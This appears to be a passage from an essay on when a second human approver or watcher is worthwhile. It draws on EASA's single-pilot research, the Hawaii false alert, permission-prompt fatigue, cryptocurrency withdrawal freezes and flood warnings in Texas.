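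Aviation regulators face a similar question about whether a second person must watch continuously. Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise on long flights while the other stays at the controls, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published research concluding that, with present cockpits, this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The concerns included a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming ill, the loss of cross-checking, and the grogginess of a resting pilot woken to take over in an emergency.

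In the cost test for pilots, p is the chance of a dangerous event in an hour of flight, and m is the chance that a lone pilot fails to deal with it. A second pilot may add little if both are bored and watching the same instruments, but she adds much more if the first pilot collapses, because two people seldom fall ill at the same moment. Contaminated food could make both ill if they ate the same meal, so many airlines give them different ones.

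EASA kept the second pilot because nobody had shown that flying with one pilot at the controls is equally safe, though EASA did not show that it is more dangerous. Putting the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard makes sense when one accident could kill hundreds of people and accidents are so rare that the risk is largely a guess. The same approach would be wasteful for ordinary payments, where a second check can easily cost more than the losses it prevents.

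### When a second approver is the wrong remedy

If both approvers see the same false display, they will both miss the danger, so m − j is zero and a second check isn't worthwhile, however little effort it takes. A second officer could have helped in Hawaii only because the recording included the word "exercise". If the supervisor had left it out, everyone in the room would have had the same reason to believe in the attack, and two officers would probably have sent the alert together. They could have discovered the mistake by calling Pacific Command back on a number they already had.

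A second approver is also a poor remedy when the first is already approving too many requests to read them, like a programmer who answers 50 permission prompts a day. The second will soon stop reading them too, and the organisation will have doubled the work. It should first cut the number of requests that reach people, then consider whether the rest are worth a second person's time.

When seconds matter, it is often better to let one person act and give others the power to stop or reverse the action. A cryptocurrency exchange could let any member of its security staff freeze withdrawals alone but require two people to resume them. Staff will sometimes freeze withdrawals by mistake and delay customers needlessly, but this does less harm than letting a theft continue while they look for a second approver.

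Weather service forecasters had to make this kind of choice during the Texas flood. The South Fork had no river gauges above Hunt, so from about 3:38 a.m. they phoned the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office to find out what was happening, but nobody answered. At 4:03 they relied on radar and rain gauges and issued a flash flood emergency, their most serious warning, to phones in the area. They first got through to the sheriff's office at 4:32, so waiting for local confirmation would have delayed the warning by another 29 minutes.
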